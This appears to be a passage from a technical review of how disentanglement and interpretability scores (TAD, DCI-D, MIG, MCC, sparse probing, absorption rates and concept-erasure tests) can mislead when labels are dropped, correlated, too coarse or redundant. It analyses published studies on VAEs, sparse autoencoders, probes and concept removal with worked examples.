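Dropping correlated labels is reasonable because it avoids false negatives, in which clean features score low. TAD adds up differences in AUROC, the probability that a feature ranks a random image with the attribute above a random image without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If two balanced labels are independent and each has a perfect copy among the features, the copies' AUROCs for either label are 1 and 0.5, and the gap is 0.5. If the labels agree on 89 percent of images, the copy of the other label reaches 0.89 and the gap shrinks to 0.11, although both features are still clean.

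However, the threshold is too loose to justify calling the remaining attributes independent. If two balanced labels agree on 75 percent of images, their correlation is 0.5, but knowing one removes just under 20 percent of the other's entropy, so both stay on the list. The largest gap that clean copies can get is then 0.25, half the maximum for independent labels. A rare attribute can also pass even if it occurs only in images that have another label. For example, if 4 percent of images have an attribute, and all of them also have a label that applies to half the dataset, knowing that label removes only 17 percent of the attribute's entropy.

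Later papers that use TAD give other reasons for choosing it. *InfoDiffusion* (2023) used it for CelebA because it "accounts for the presence of correlated and imbalanced attributes". A simulation by Yeats and colleagues gives some support to the claim about imbalance. With one label and two features, TAD was 0.417 when the label was balanced and 0.412 when only about one example in fifty was positive. TAD accounts for correlated attributes by leaving them out of the score.

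*Diffusion Bridge AutoEncoders for Unsupervised Representation Learning* (2024) describes attributes above the threshold as "highly correlated and therefore entangled". This is wrong, because labels can be correlated without the learned features being entangled. The mistake makes excluding these attributes look harmless by implying that no network could separate them. But some men in the photographs may wear lipstick and many women do not, so a network could learn gender and lipstick separately, and an evaluation should find any feature that mixes them.

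TAD shortens the list a second time, and differently for each network. An attribute counts only if some feature detects it with an AUROC of at least 0.75, so networks that detect different attributes get scores on different lists. The best model of Yeats and colleagues scored 0.543 over five attributes, or 0.109 per attribute. A β-VAE, a variational autoencoder with extra pressure towards independent features, scored 0.307 over two attributes, or 0.154 per attribute. Their model therefore has a higher total but a smaller average gap. They intended the total to reward a network for detecting more attributes, which is reasonable, but a reader who takes TAD as a measure of separation alone would draw the wrong conclusion.

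*Denoising Multi-Beta VAE* (2025) reports a TAD of 0.000 ± 0.000 on CelebA for InfoVAE, one of its baselines. The same cutoff explains this score. TAD is a sum of gaps, so it is exactly zero when no attribute passes the cutoff, and an exact tie between the two best features in every run would be a strange coincidence. The zero therefore almost certainly means that no single feature detected any listed attribute well enough to pass, and it doesn't show whether the features mix attributes.

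### Factors missing from the features

When the network fails to encode a factor, DCI-D can stay at 1 even with every label on the list. Joshi and colleagues prove this for independent factors when the network copies *m* of the *K* factors into one feature each and loses the rest:

1. To predict an encoded factor, the regressor needs only its copy, so all the importance in that column falls on one feature.
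2. To predict a lost factor, no feature helps, so with enough data every importance in that column approaches zero.
3. Each feature's row therefore has a single non-zero entry, and its disentanglement is 1.
4. DCI-D is an average of these values with weights that add up to 1, so it is also 1.

Completeness also stays at 1 if the average weights each label by its total importance, as theirs does, so only informativeness falls. A network that encodes one factor out of ten gets a DCI-D of 1 and an average R² of 0.1.

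Joshi and colleagues also tested this with constructed features, but they describe the result in two incompatible ways. In the overview of their findings, they say that DCI-D still gives a perfect disentanglement score after nine of ten factors are gone. When they describe the experiment itself, they say that DCI-D "declines steadily" as factors disappear, much as R² does, and they count this in its favour. In the appendix, they return to the first version and use the proof to explain a false positive in the same experiment.

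The regressor could account for the contradiction. The second step of the proof needs the importances for a lost factor to vanish. They do with lasso, a linear regression that sets weak weights to exactly zero. But common software for boosted trees, such as scikit-learn, rescales the importances for each label so that they add up to 1, however badly the trees predict it. A lost factor then contributes as much importance as an encoded one. If that importance spreads evenly over the *m* features, the score becomes

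$$\text{DCI-D} = \frac{m}{K}\,\log_K m.$$

For ten factors, this gives 0.86 when the network encodes nine of them, 0.35 when it encodes five, and 0 when it encodes one. Joshi and colleagues mention both lasso and boosted trees as regressors for DCI-D, so each description could be right for one of them. DCI-D doesn't measure what it should in either case. With lasso it ignores lost factors, and with rescaled importances it gives perfectly clean features a lower disentanglement score.

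MCC has a similar ambiguity. Joshi and colleagues average only over the matched pairs, so a single feature that perfectly matches one of ten labels gets an MCC of 1. Averaging over all ten labels, with a zero for each unmatched label, gives 0.1. Both conventions fit the usual description of MCC as an average correlation after matching, so a paper has to state which one it uses.

R² is the natural check for lost factors, but it can fall even when no information is lost. In one condition of the experiment, one factor was the cube of another. A network that dropped it lost no information, and R² correctly stayed near 1. In another condition, one factor depended jointly on two others, as voltage depends on current and resistance. Dropping that factor also lost no information, but the regressors did not recover the relationship from 1,000 samples, so R² fell anyway.

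An average R² also doesn't show how the loss is spread across factors. An average of 0.9 over ten factors could mean that the network has lost one factor completely, or that it encodes all ten with a little noise. Reporting R² for each label separately distinguishes these cases and requires no extra computation.

### Averaging over many labels

Averages hide mixed features in the same way. Suppose a network encodes *K* independent yes-or-no labels with *K* features. Each feature is a clean copy of one label, except for two features that are the sum and difference of the same pair of labels. The table shows how the scores change as the number of clean features grows. DCI-D is computed with linear regression.

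| Labels | *D* of each mixed feature | DCI-D | MCC | MIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| 40 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

DCI-D rises fastest because a longer list of labels both raises the *D* of the mixed features and reduces their weight in the average. MCC and MIG are affected only by the averaging. With 40 labels, all three scores would lead a reader to think that the network had separated nearly everything. That is true of 38 labels, but the scores would mislead someone who wants to change one of the other two.

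### Networks trained on correlated factors

In the largest test of this effect on trained networks, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2021, *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*) trained 4,260 models on versions of Shapes3D, dSprites and MPI3D with one pair of factors correlated. In one version of Shapes3D, for example, larger objects tended to appear at larger viewing angles. The researchers drew the two factors, $c_1$ and $c_2$, with a probability proportional to $e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}$, where *d* is the difference between them after scaling both to the same range, so a smaller σ makes the correlation stronger. The other factors stayed independent. For each dataset and correlation strength in the unsupervised part of the study, they trained 180 variational autoencoders, covering six methods, six settings of each and five random seeds.

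To measure how mixed a pair of factors was, they trained boosted trees to predict every factor and recorded each feature's importance. They linked a feature to a factor if its importance exceeded a threshold, then found the highest threshold at which the two factors were connected through shared features. A pair that connects at a high threshold is strongly entangled.

When size and viewing angle were most strongly correlated in Shapes3D, their average entanglement was 0.38, compared with a median of 0.09 for the other pairs. As the correlation weakened, their entanglement fell to 0.26, then 0.13, and finally 0.08 when the factors were independent. The effect was much smaller on dSprites, where the correlated pair scored 0.17 against 0.13 for the others, and on MPI3D, where it scored 0.20 against 0.16. The scores also depended on the measure used. When Träuble and colleagues used mutual information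 instead of tree importances, the MPI3D pair scored 0.54, but it scored 0.49 even without any correlation.

The global scores showed no clear trend with the strength of the correlation, whether the test images had the same correlation or independent factors. Träuble and colleagues attribute this partly to averaging over many factors, which is plausible because the expected effect is small. Shapes3D has six factors, so by the calculation above, mixing one pair completely would lower DCI-D only from 1 to 0.84. The 180 models also differed in method, settings and seed, which can easily hide a drop of that size. Even the model with the highest DCI-D among the 180 trained with the strongest correlation used two features that both mixed size and viewing angle.

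Most scores missed the entanglement even when Träuble and colleagues computed them for the two correlated factors alone. Only DCI-D tracked it, while the others showed a weak trend or none. They had expected this for two older scores, which measure how well a classifier identifies the factor an experimenter held fixed. The form of the mixing may explain the result for MIG. Typically, one feature roughly followed the sum of the two factors and the other followed their difference. For balanced yes-or-no labels, the MIG of the sum and difference rises with the correlation between the factors when the test data share that correlation.

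### Why correlated data favour mixing

A variational autoencoder normally treats its features as independent. If each feature encodes one factor, the model also treats the factors as independent, so small objects are as likely to appear at large angles as large objects are. If size and angle are correlated in the data, the model assigns too much probability to images that rarely or never occur, which leaves less for the images that do.

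Träuble and colleagues prove that such a model cannot reach the best possible likelihood, while a mixed one can. The size of the loss follows from their argument. If $p^*$ is the true distribution of two correlated factors and $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the separate distributions that the disentangled model implies, the expected loss in log-likelihood is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^* \,\|\, q_1 q_2) = I(c_1; c_2) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^*_1 \,\|\, q_1) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^*_2 \,\|\, q_2).$$

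Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the information lost when one distribution is used to approximate another. It is never negative, so the loss is at least the mutual information between the factors. For two normally distributed factors with a correlation of 0.78, that is 0.68 bits per image. A model can avoid this loss by using mixed features, because the sum and difference of two such factors with equal spread are independent and so satisfy the model's independence assumption exactly.

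This creates a bias towards mixing but doesn't make it inevitable. The proof concerns models with independent features trained for likelihood alone, and the methods in the study added other pressures that sometimes counteracted this bias. The methods often separated weakly correlated factors. When Träuble and colleagues trained on pairs of images that differed in only one factor, the networks often reached a perfect DCI-D at every correlation strength.

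The mixed features usually still contained the information. A linear regression fitted on 100 labelled images could replace the two mixed features with separate ones, which lowered the entanglement on Shapes3D from 0.38 to 0.17. With 10,000 labels, it fell only slightly further, to 0.15. A probe that uses all the features together would therefore have shown little wrong with these networks.

A network thus tends to mix factors that are correlated in its training data, and those are the factors whose labels an evaluator is most tempted to drop. On CelebA, excluding "male" and "wearing lipstick" removes one of the pairs that training most strongly pushes a network to mix, and the score can improve for that reason alone.

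### When two labels were enough

There is evidence that a short list of labels can still be useful. In *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019) tested whether a few labelled examples are enough to choose the best of many trained networks. They trained 23,040 models on four synthetic datasets and scored each with 100 or 1,000 labelled images. In one condition, the images had labels for only two randomly chosen factors. They then compared the resulting model rankings with those from a test on 10,000 fully labelled images.

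On dSprites, model rankings based on labels for only two factors still correlated strongly with the full test scores. The correlation was stronger when all the factors were kept but each was sorted into at most five values, or when 10 percent of the labels were replaced with random ones. The paper concluded that missing factors do "not have a dramatic impact" on choosing a model, but recommended labelling more factors coarsely over labelling fewer precisely.

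Missing labels did more harm when Locatello and colleagues used the labels to train models as well as to choose between them. With 100 labeled examples, adding the labels to the training objective beat using them only to choose a model in 64.8 percent of comparisons when the labels were coarse and 67.5 percent when they were noisy. When the labels covered only two factors, adding them to the objective was better in exactly half of the comparisons.

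This result is compatible with that of Träuble and colleagues because the factors in all four datasets were independent. Without correlations, the data don't favor mixing any particular pair, and how well a network separates factors depends largely on its training method, settings and seed, so two factors can serve as a sample of the rest. When the mixing is concentrated in one correlated pair, a random choice of two factors will usually miss it. The chance of choosing that pair is one in ten on dSprites, which has five factors, and one in 780 on CelebA, which has 40 attributes.

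Scores can also be wrong even when they rank networks correctly. If leaving out labels raises every network's DCI-D by a similar amount, the best network still comes first, but its score overstates how well it separates the factors. Locatello and colleagues noted that existing scores are designed to measure disentanglement of all the factors, and that it is unclear how to adapt them to only some. A short list of labels can therefore be good enough for choosing between networks trained on independent factors. To claim that a feature responds to lipstick and not to gender, an evaluator needs both labels and enough images where the two don't follow their usual pairing.

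## Labels that are too coarse, too fine or redundant

An evaluator who has labels for everything that varies can still get misleading scores, because a system often has several correct descriptions. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with a current flowing through a resistor. Four quantities influence the sensor readings: temperature *T*, resistance *R*, current *I* and voltage *V*. Instruments can measure each of them separately, but two physical laws tie them together:

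$$R = R_0\,\bigl(1+\alpha(T-T_0)\bigr), \qquad V = IR.$$

Here $R_0$ is the resistance at a reference temperature $T_0$, and α depends on the material. Four labels with two constraints leave two degrees of freedom. If the current isn't zero, any two labels determine the other two, except for the pair of temperature and resistance. This gives five complete lists of two labels, and the recordings give no reason to prefer one over another.

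The score still depends on which list of labels the evaluator picks. Suppose a network has one feature for voltage and one for current. Against the labels "voltage" and "current", its DCI-D from linear regression is 1. Against "temperature" and "current", the regressor needs both features to recover the temperature, because it has to remove the effect of the current from the voltage. If current and resistance vary independently by the same small percentage, the standardised weights for temperature are 1.41 on voltage and 1 on current, and DCI-D falls to 0.41. The voltage feature gets a disentanglement of 1 and the current feature gets 0, although only the current feature copies a label on the list, because DCI-D measures which labels a feature helps to predict and the current feature helps with both.

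### When one label is a function of others

An evaluator could try to avoid the choice by listing all four quantities as labels. A network with a clean feature for each should then score 1. Joshi and colleagues tested perfect features in experiments where one factor was a function of another. MCC and R² stayed near 1, but DCI-D dipped. The dip shrank as the number of factors grew from 5 to 20, but larger samples did not remove it.

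Their standard example is $z_2 = z_1^3$. A decision tree splits the data by asking whether a feature exceeds a threshold, and every threshold on $z_1$ corresponds to one on its cube. To a tree, the two copies are therefore interchangeable. If it uses them equally often for both labels and each label carries the same total importance, the score with *K* labels is

$$\text{DCI-D} = 1 - \frac{2}{K}\log_K 2.$$

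This gives 0.83 for five labels and 0.98 for twenty, which fits the shrinking dip.

A linear probe gives the perfect features a DCI-D of 1 in this example. Joshi and colleagues attribute this to $z_1$ and its cube being uncorrelated when $z_1$ is normally distributed, but the two have a correlation of 3/√15, or 0.77. The conclusion still holds because each label has an exact copy among the features, and any weight on the other feature would make the prediction worse. When the law relating the labels is linear, as it is between temperature and resistance, the two copies are rescaled versions of each other. The probe can then divide the weight between them in any proportion, so a DCI-D of 1 is no longer guaranteed.

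A network can drop a label such as voltage without losing information if two other labels jointly determine it, but none of the scores tested, including R², accounted for this. Scores based on mutual information fell even when the dropped label was only the cube of another.

Scores that compare one feature with one label can't detect this kind of redundancy. For example, if two independent labels are each +1 or −1 with equal probability and a third is their product, neither of the first two alone carries any information about the third, but together they determine it. R² can detect the redundancy because its probe uses all the features, but whether it does depends on the probe and the data. If current and resistance each vary by about 10 percent around their means, their product, voltage, is almost a weighted sum of the two, and even a linear probe explains 99.5 percent of its variance. If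 two independent factors have means of zero instead, a linear probe explains none of the variance in their product.

### Feature splitting: fine features and a coarse label

A coarse label can be worked out from a finer one, but not the other way round. A word that starts with a lowercase "l" must start with the letter L, but a word that starts with L may start with a capital. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found that the label "starts with L" corresponded to two features in one SAE trained on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. One feature was for lowercase letters and the other for capitals. This is called feature splitting, and the researchers don't think it is necessarily a problem, because an analyst can easily find both features and may prefer either level of detail.

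A score can count a feature as wrong just because it is broader or narrower than the label. Suppose a test set has 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), of which 250 start with "l" and 250 with "L". Of the lowercase ones, 25 are the word "light". The table gives each feature's F1, which combines precision (the share of its activations that are correct) with recall (the share of labelled cases it detects).

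| Feature fires on | F1 for "starts with L" | F1 for "starts with lowercase l" |
|---|---|---|
| Lowercase l only | 0.67 | 1 |
| Any L | 1 | 0.67 |
| Any L except "light" | 0.97 | 0.62 |

The lowercase feature scores perfectly against the fine label but only mediocrely against the coarse one. If the network also has a clean feature for capital L, the two features are equally informative about "starts with L", so the MIG for that label is 0. The R² is still 1, because the sum of the two features recovers the label. This kind of splitting may be one reason Mueller and colleagues found low completeness for SAE features.

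In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tested how much such mismatches affect comparisons between SAEs. He trained 35 SAEs on synthetic activations built from 16,384 known features, so he could measure how closely each SAE's directions matched the true ones. He then scored the SAEs with sparse probing, which picks the *k* SAE features most useful for predicting a label and trains a classifier on those alone. Some labels were single true features. Others were combinations, such as "either of these two features is active", because a human label like "is the letter L" may cover several features of a network.

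When each probe used one SAE feature, the rank correlation between the probing score and true quality was 0.70 for single-feature labels and 0.48 for combined ones. With 16 features, it was 0.49 for single-feature labels and 0.87 for combined ones. The gap with one feature could partly be chance, since there were only 35 SAEs. The gap with 16 features is much larger and is clearly explained by nearly every SAE exceeding 99 percent accuracy on the single-feature labels, which left little to rank. The number of features a probe may use therefore has to suit the label. The combined labels also included "and" labels, which are finer than any single true feature, so the result is not only about coarse labels.

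### Feature absorption: a general feature with gaps

The last row of the table is modelled on a case that Chanin and colleagues found. An SAE feature detected words starting with S (F1 of 0.81) but did not fire on "short", where a separate feature for that word fired instead. They called this "feature absorption" because the specific feature takes over some of the general feature's cases.

Feature absorption also appeared in a toy model with four true features in perpendicular directions and an SAE with four units. The SAE recovered all four features when they occurred independently. But when feature 1 could occur only if feature 0 was also present, as "short" occurs only among words starting with S, the unit for feature 0 stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present, and the unit for feature 1 came to represent the sum of both.

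Training favours the general feature with a gap because it lowers the sparsity penalty. With separate units, an input that contains both features needs two units active at strength 1, for a total activation of 2. If the decoder directions have length 1, a single unit pointing along the sum of the two features reconstructs the input equally well with an activation of only √2, about 1.41.

To show that this was happening in the language model, they gave it prompts that asked for a word's first letter. Setting the "short" feature to zero weakened the model's preference for the correct letter far more than removing any other SAE feature did. When they then removed only the feature's component along the direction of a linear probe for S, the feature no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore using the information that "short" starts with S, but the feature that seemed to stand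 for S did not carry it.

F1 does not reliably show which mismatch matters more. In the table, the feature that omits "light" scores 0.97 for "starts with L", compared with 0.67 for the lowercase feature. But someone who inspects only the examples that activate a feature most strongly would never notice that "light" is missing. For a feature meant to flag deceptive behaviour, a gap like that could matter more than a clean split.

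Chanin and colleagues separate the two by adding features to a sparse probe one at a time and counting a split when an additional feature raises F1 by more than 0.03. Adding the capital feature to the lowercase one raises F1 by 0.33, while adding a feature for "light" to the general one raises it by just under 0.03. If "light" made up 10 percent of the L tokens instead of 5 percent, the gain would be 0.05 and would count as a split. The distinction is one of degree, because in both cases several features together cover the label. The main difference is that people have a name for "capital L" but none for "L except light".

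Once the test has found the split features for a letter, absorption is counted among the words that all of them miss but a linear probe classifies correctly. One other feature must have the largest effect on the model's answer by a clear margin and also point slightly in the probe's direction. The rate is

$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{absorbed words}}{\text{words the probe classifies correctly}}.$$

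The authors chose the thresholds by inspecting cases, and they consider the absorption rate an underestimate because it ignores cases where absorption is spread across several features. The rate also can't be used beyond layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has moved the spelling information to a later position in the prompt. Absorption appeared in every SAE they tested and was more common in larger and sparser ones.

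*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) turned absorption into a benchmark score that covers all layers and includes partial and shared absorption. Matryoshka SAEs, whose training nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, scored best, although they reconstructed the activations slightly worse than other designs. The benchmark treats absorption as a fault in the features, which assumes that "starts with S" is the right label for the general feature.

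### Whether SAEs learn the hierarchy in the labels

In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) question that assumption. They examined 36 SAEs from the benchmark on 168,964 tokens, with labels nested by spelling, so that "starts with st" lies inside "starts with s". For each label, they considered the SAE features that fired on at least 70 percent of the label's tokens and took the one that fired on the fewest tokens overall.

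The feature chosen for a letter roughly matched that letter in only 5 percent of cases. Most features were wider. For example, the feature for "b" also fired on "getBean" and "listBox". Features generally favoured tokens with the letter in second place, so the SAEs seemed to have learned something like "this letter near the start". The 70 percent rule accounts for part of the mismatch. A clean lowercase feature that covers half of a letter's tokens can't qualify, so the method skips it and picks a wider one.

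Only 0.8 percent of the 58,104 nested pairs of labels led to features nested in the same way. For 39 percent, both labels led to the same feature, as with "w" and "wa", so the labels were finer than anything the method could find in the SAE. Another 29 percent led to features that weren't nested. For example, the feature for "tw" ended up under "w" instead of "t".

Zhang and colleagues suggest that absorption can be an overlap between two of the model's own concepts. In one SAE, the "s" feature missed 682 tokens that start with S, and 306 of these activated a feature for the fragment "st", which also fired on "estanding". They report that for 99.99 percent of absorbing features, the set of tokens that activated the feature neither contained the general feature's set nor lay within it. This is weak evidence, because an absorbing feature fires on tokens where the general one does not, so its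 set can't lie within the general feature's. Stronger evidence is that about half of the tokens that activated absorbing features did not start with the letter, so the specific features were often not special cases of the label.

Other results from the same experiments suggest that the SAE is partly responsible for the missed tokens. As the number of active features per token increased, the probability that the general feature fired along with the specific one rose from 0.41 to 0.91 and then to 0.99, by which point the general feature was too broad to have one meaning. The labels and the language model stayed the same, so the labels alone can't explain why the general feature often failed to fire when few features were active. In SAEs that keep only the *k* strongest features, the general feature usually did respond to the missed tokens, but too weakly to be in the top *k*.

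Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, looked for hierarchies without fixing the labels in advance. They trained six types of SAE on the outputs of three image encoders and linked two features as parent and child if the parent was active in at least 90 percent of the child's activations, weighted by strength. They used the similarity of the images that activated each feature to check whether children were more specific than their parents. On the class hierarchy of ImageNet, a standard image collection, this check put 94 percent of parent–child pairs in the expected order.

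Most of the hierarchies were shallow. With CLIP, an encoder trained on images and captions, a standard SAE placed about 2,100 of its 6,144 features in the hierarchy, but only 80 were at the third level or deeper. A Matryoshka SAE with nested sparsity levels had 1,147 that deep. The version with nested dictionaries, the type that did best on absorption in Karvonen and colleagues' benchmark, had only two features that deep. Its children were about as likely to be more general than their parents as more specific. Low absorption on a spelling task doesn't guarantee a useful hierarchy, at least on images. One design with a built-in hierarchy did even worse. Its parents and children fired together as intended, but the children were usually less specific than their parents and often had no recognisable meaning.

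Even among linked features, stronger activation of a child often went with weaker activation of its parent, which Grandien and colleagues call soft absorption. Complete absorption is harder to study with their method, because it doesn't link a parent to a child if the parent is inactive for more than about a tenth of the child's activations. We therefore can't tell from the study how many sensible parent–child relations absorption has broken.

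### Finding out whether the feature or the label is at fault

A linear probe is a good first check when a feature misses part of a label. If a probe trained on the activations also fails on the missed cases, the network may not represent the label there, in which case the SAE didn't cause the miss. If the probe succeeds, as it did for "short", the information was in the activations and the SAE encoded it elsewhere. Removing other features one at a time then shows which of them the network uses, but only on a task whose answer depends on the label, such as naming the first letter.

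When a feature's misses follow a pattern that people can name, the evaluator can score the feature again with a finer label. But almost any failure can be explained by a label invented after the fact. Zhang and colleagues, for example, report a rule describing the feature for "b" that scored 0.93 on held-out tokens but had an F1 of only 0.55 on the model's whole vocabulary. A new label therefore needs testing on data that includes many cases where the feature should not activate.

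Features and labels can both be reasonable but follow different principles. One of the hierarchies that Grandien and colleagues found in CLIP groups swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables under "pool". That parent feature is a mistake when judged against a list of visual categories. But CLIP learned from captions, and the grouping is correct for predicting which captions contain the word "pool". Better data can't settle which standard to use. An evaluator who wants to find swimming pools in photographs can still count the billiard tables as errors.

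## Which other concepts are checked in probing, concept removal and steering

The scores discussed so far compare many features with a whole list of labels, whereas probing, concept removal and steering usually start from a single concept, such as gender. The evaluator then checks a few other attributes, called control concepts, to see whether the probe also detects them or the edit also changes them. A side effect on an attribute outside these controls doesn't count against the method.

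### Probes that read the wrong attribute

The labels "female" and "wearing lipstick" are both balanced and match on 89 percent of the photographs, so a probe that detects only lipstick predicts "female" with 89 percent accuracy. Higher accuracy rules out a pure lipstick detector, but the probe could still respond to both attributes. The table gives the accuracy of three probes, with ties broken at random.

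| Probe reads | "Female", labels agree on 89% | "Lipstick", labels agree on 89% | "Female", labels independent | "Lipstick", labels independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 100% | 89% | 100% | 50% |
| Lipstick | 89% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Both equally | 94.5% | 94.5% | 75% | 75% |

On the correlated photographs, even the clean gender probe predicts lipstick well, so a high accuracy on a second label doesn't prove that a probe mixes the two. The decorrelated test set separates the three probes clearly, but nobody can build it without lipstick labels. (Pairs of images that differ in one attribute would also work.)

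Mueller and colleagues tested each linear probe on all four labelled concepts in their generated sentences, using a test set where the concepts vary independently. Each probe was almost perfect on its own concept and at chance on the other three. This rules out a "science" probe that detects sentiment or tense, but not one that detects words like "scientist" and "theory", because the dataset has no separate label for vocabulary.

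A missing control can change an audit's conclusion. *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* (Labroo, Qian and Knill, 2026) examines neural networks that grade spoken English. It uses linear probes to detect attributes that should not affect the grade, such as a speaker's first language. In the training data, 135 Dutch speakers averaged 4.46 on a scale from 0 to 6, and everyone else averaged 3.64. A probe for "Dutch" could therefore be detecting proficiency rather than first language.

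A rough calculation suggests that a classifier that knew only a speaker's proficiency score would identify Dutch speakers with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two groups) of about 63 percent. The actual probe reached 66 percent on a grader that reads transcripts. The calculation assumes that scores are roughly normally distributed, with a standard deviation of about 1.2 points estimated from the shares of speakers above each proficiency threshold.

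Labroo and colleagues also measured whether the grade rises when the activations move in the probe's direction. Their measure, a cosine distance, is 1 if the direction has no effect on the grade and below 1 if it raises the grade. Between two successive layers of the transcript grader, the distance fell from 0.91 to 0.52 for "Dutch" and from 0.81 to 0.46 for a probe that detected at least basic proficiency. Labroo and colleagues attribute the "Dutch" result to the score gap in the data, which is plausible, though favouritism towards Dutch speakers could also contribute. Without the proficiency figures, the result would have looked like favouritism. Training the probe on Dutch and other speakers with equal human scores would help separate the two explanations.

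A second grader, which also processes the recording, shows that a network can encode an attribute without using it much. Its probe for "Dutch" reached 88.5 percent accuracy, but the cosine distance was 0.96. The accuracy may be too high, because the probe was tested on the same 1,657 speakers it was trained on, and the layer has more dimensions (2,048) than there were speakers.

### Removing a concept, with unrelated and related controls

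Concept removal, or concept erasure, edits the activations until a probe can no longer predict a target concept. Setting every activation to zero would also achieve this, so evaluators check whether probes can still predict the control concepts. (SAEBench, the benchmark by Karvonen and colleagues, also includes tests based on concept removal.)

In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) tested how much the choice of controls matters. They removed each of CelebA's 40 attributes from CLIP's image representations. For each target, they used the five attributes least correlated with it as one set of controls and the five most correlated as another. For "male", the least correlated are narrow eyes, blurry, straight hair, receding hairline and pale skin, and the most correlated are lipstick, heavy makeup, no beard, attractive and five o'clock shadow.

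Their evaluation works as follows:

1. Train a new nonlinear probe on the edited activations. Its accuracy minus the accuracy of always guessing the more common answer is the leakage.
2. Measure how far accuracy on the controls has fallen, averaged over the five.
3. Set a budget for this damage, such as 1 percentage point.
4. For each method, choose the edit with the least leakage among those within the budget.

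The table shows the results for a budget of 1 point. "At chance" is the number of attributes for which leakage was at most half a point in either direction, and "within budget" is the number for which the method had at least one valid edit.

| Method | Least correlated: at chance | Within budget | Most correlated: at chance | Within budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANCE++ | 35 | 39 | 15 | 19 |
| MANCE+ | 34 | 40 | 17 | 22 |
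| MANCE | 32 | 40 | 23 | 40 |
| INLP | 26 | 40 | 26 | 40 |
| LEACE + CovMatch | 21 | 37 | 9 | 12 |
| LEACE | 15 | 39 | 11 | 20 |
| Obliviator | 15 | 15 | 2 | 2 |
| AmbCE++ | 15 | 20 | 1 | 3 |
| IGBP | 10 | 36 | 13 | 40 |

MANCE++, the method that Avitan and colleagues recommend, drops from first place to fourth when the controls are related to the target. INLP, an older method that repeatedly trains a linear probe and deletes its direction, rises from fourth to first.

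Comparing the three versions of MANCE suggests why. The basic version makes many small edits and moves activations only along directions where similar natural activations vary. MANCE+ first applies LEACE, a one-step formula that removes everything a linear probe could read. MANCE++ also applies CovMatch, which removes differences in spread between the two classes. Each added stage brings a few more attributes to chance with unrelated controls, but it reduces the number at chance with related controls, probably because the one-step edits already exceed the budget and leave no smaller edit to fall back on. LEACE and CovMatch together stayed within the budget for only 12 attributes.

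The reversal depends on the tight budget. With a budget of 5 points, MANCE++ leads again even with related controls, with 33 attributes at chance against 26 for INLP. INLP's 26 also include many easy cases, such as baldness and mustaches, where guessing "no" is nearly always right. Ranking methods by the number of attributes at chance doesn't measure how badly they fail on the rest. For "male", INLP left 36.3 points of leakage under both sets of controls.

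Average leakage can mislead in the opposite way, because it covers only attributes with a valid edit. For MANCE++ at the 1-point budget, it was 0.7 points with unrelated controls and 0.5 with related ones. The test with related controls is harder and seems to give the better result, but its average leaves out 21 of the 40 attributes. Avitan and colleagues warn about this problem when they discuss Obliviator, an earlier nonlinear method, but it also applies to MANCE++, their own method.

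The measurements are also noisy. Each test used 300 images, so with five controls, 1 point of damage amounts to 15 extra errors in 1,500 predictions.

### When complete removal must damage a control

For "male", the choice of controls reverses the result. With unrelated controls, MANCE++ reduced leakage to zero within the 1-point budget. With related controls, it had no valid edit within that budget, and with budgets of 3 and 5 points it left 37.3 points of leakage, as much as LEACE alone.

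No method could have done much better on the second test. Suppose half the people in the photographs are women, and 89 percent of the women and 11 percent of the men wear lipstick. Once an edit has removed all information about gender, the activations of men and women have the same distribution. A lipstick detector must then answer "yes" equally often for both, say for a share *q* of each group. If *q* lies between 0.11 and 0.89, the detector is wrong on at least 0.89 − *q* of the women and *q* − 0.11 of the men, so its overall error rate is at least

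$$\tfrac12(0.89 - q) + \tfrac12(q - 0.11) = 0.39.$$

Other values of *q* give a larger error. For two balanced labels with correlation *r*, the best possible accuracy on the control is therefore 1 − |*r*|/2, or 61 percent here. If the detector was perfect before the edit, it loses at least 39 points. Averaged over five controls, the lipstick loss alone contributes at least 7.8 points, which exceeds an allowed average loss of 5 points unless accuracy on the other controls improves. CelebA's labels are not exactly balanced, so the actual limit differs somewhat.

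The same calculation casts doubt on the good result with unrelated controls. If MANCE++ really removed gender, it must also have made lipstick much harder to detect, and the five unrelated controls could not show this. (A probe at chance doesn't prove complete removal, since another type of probe might still find something.)

An evaluator can avoid the impossible demand by training separate lipstick detectors for men and women. A perfect edit could pass this test, because the activations can still show whether someone departs from the usual pattern for their gender. That departure means no lipstick for a woman and lipstick for a man.

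How common a control is also affects whether a method passes the test. A method that destroys the whole representation could pass with the least correlated controls only if the probes for them were little better than guessing before the edit. That may be the case for "male", since most photographs show none of its five least correlated controls, and always answering "no" is usually right. Avitan and colleagues write that such a method would pass because these controls are nearly independent of the target, but information about the controls would still be lost if the edit destroyed everything.

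Rarity may also explain an odd result for IGBP, a method that moves activations towards the decision boundary of a nonlinear probe. When IGBP removed "bald", it had a valid edit when checked against the related controls but not against the unrelated ones. The unrelated controls include smiling, which a probe could still predict 30 points better than guessing after LEACE was used to remove it, so accuracy on smiling can drop a lot. The related controls include grey hair and chubbiness, which are rare, so accuracy on them stays high even if the probe learns nothing.

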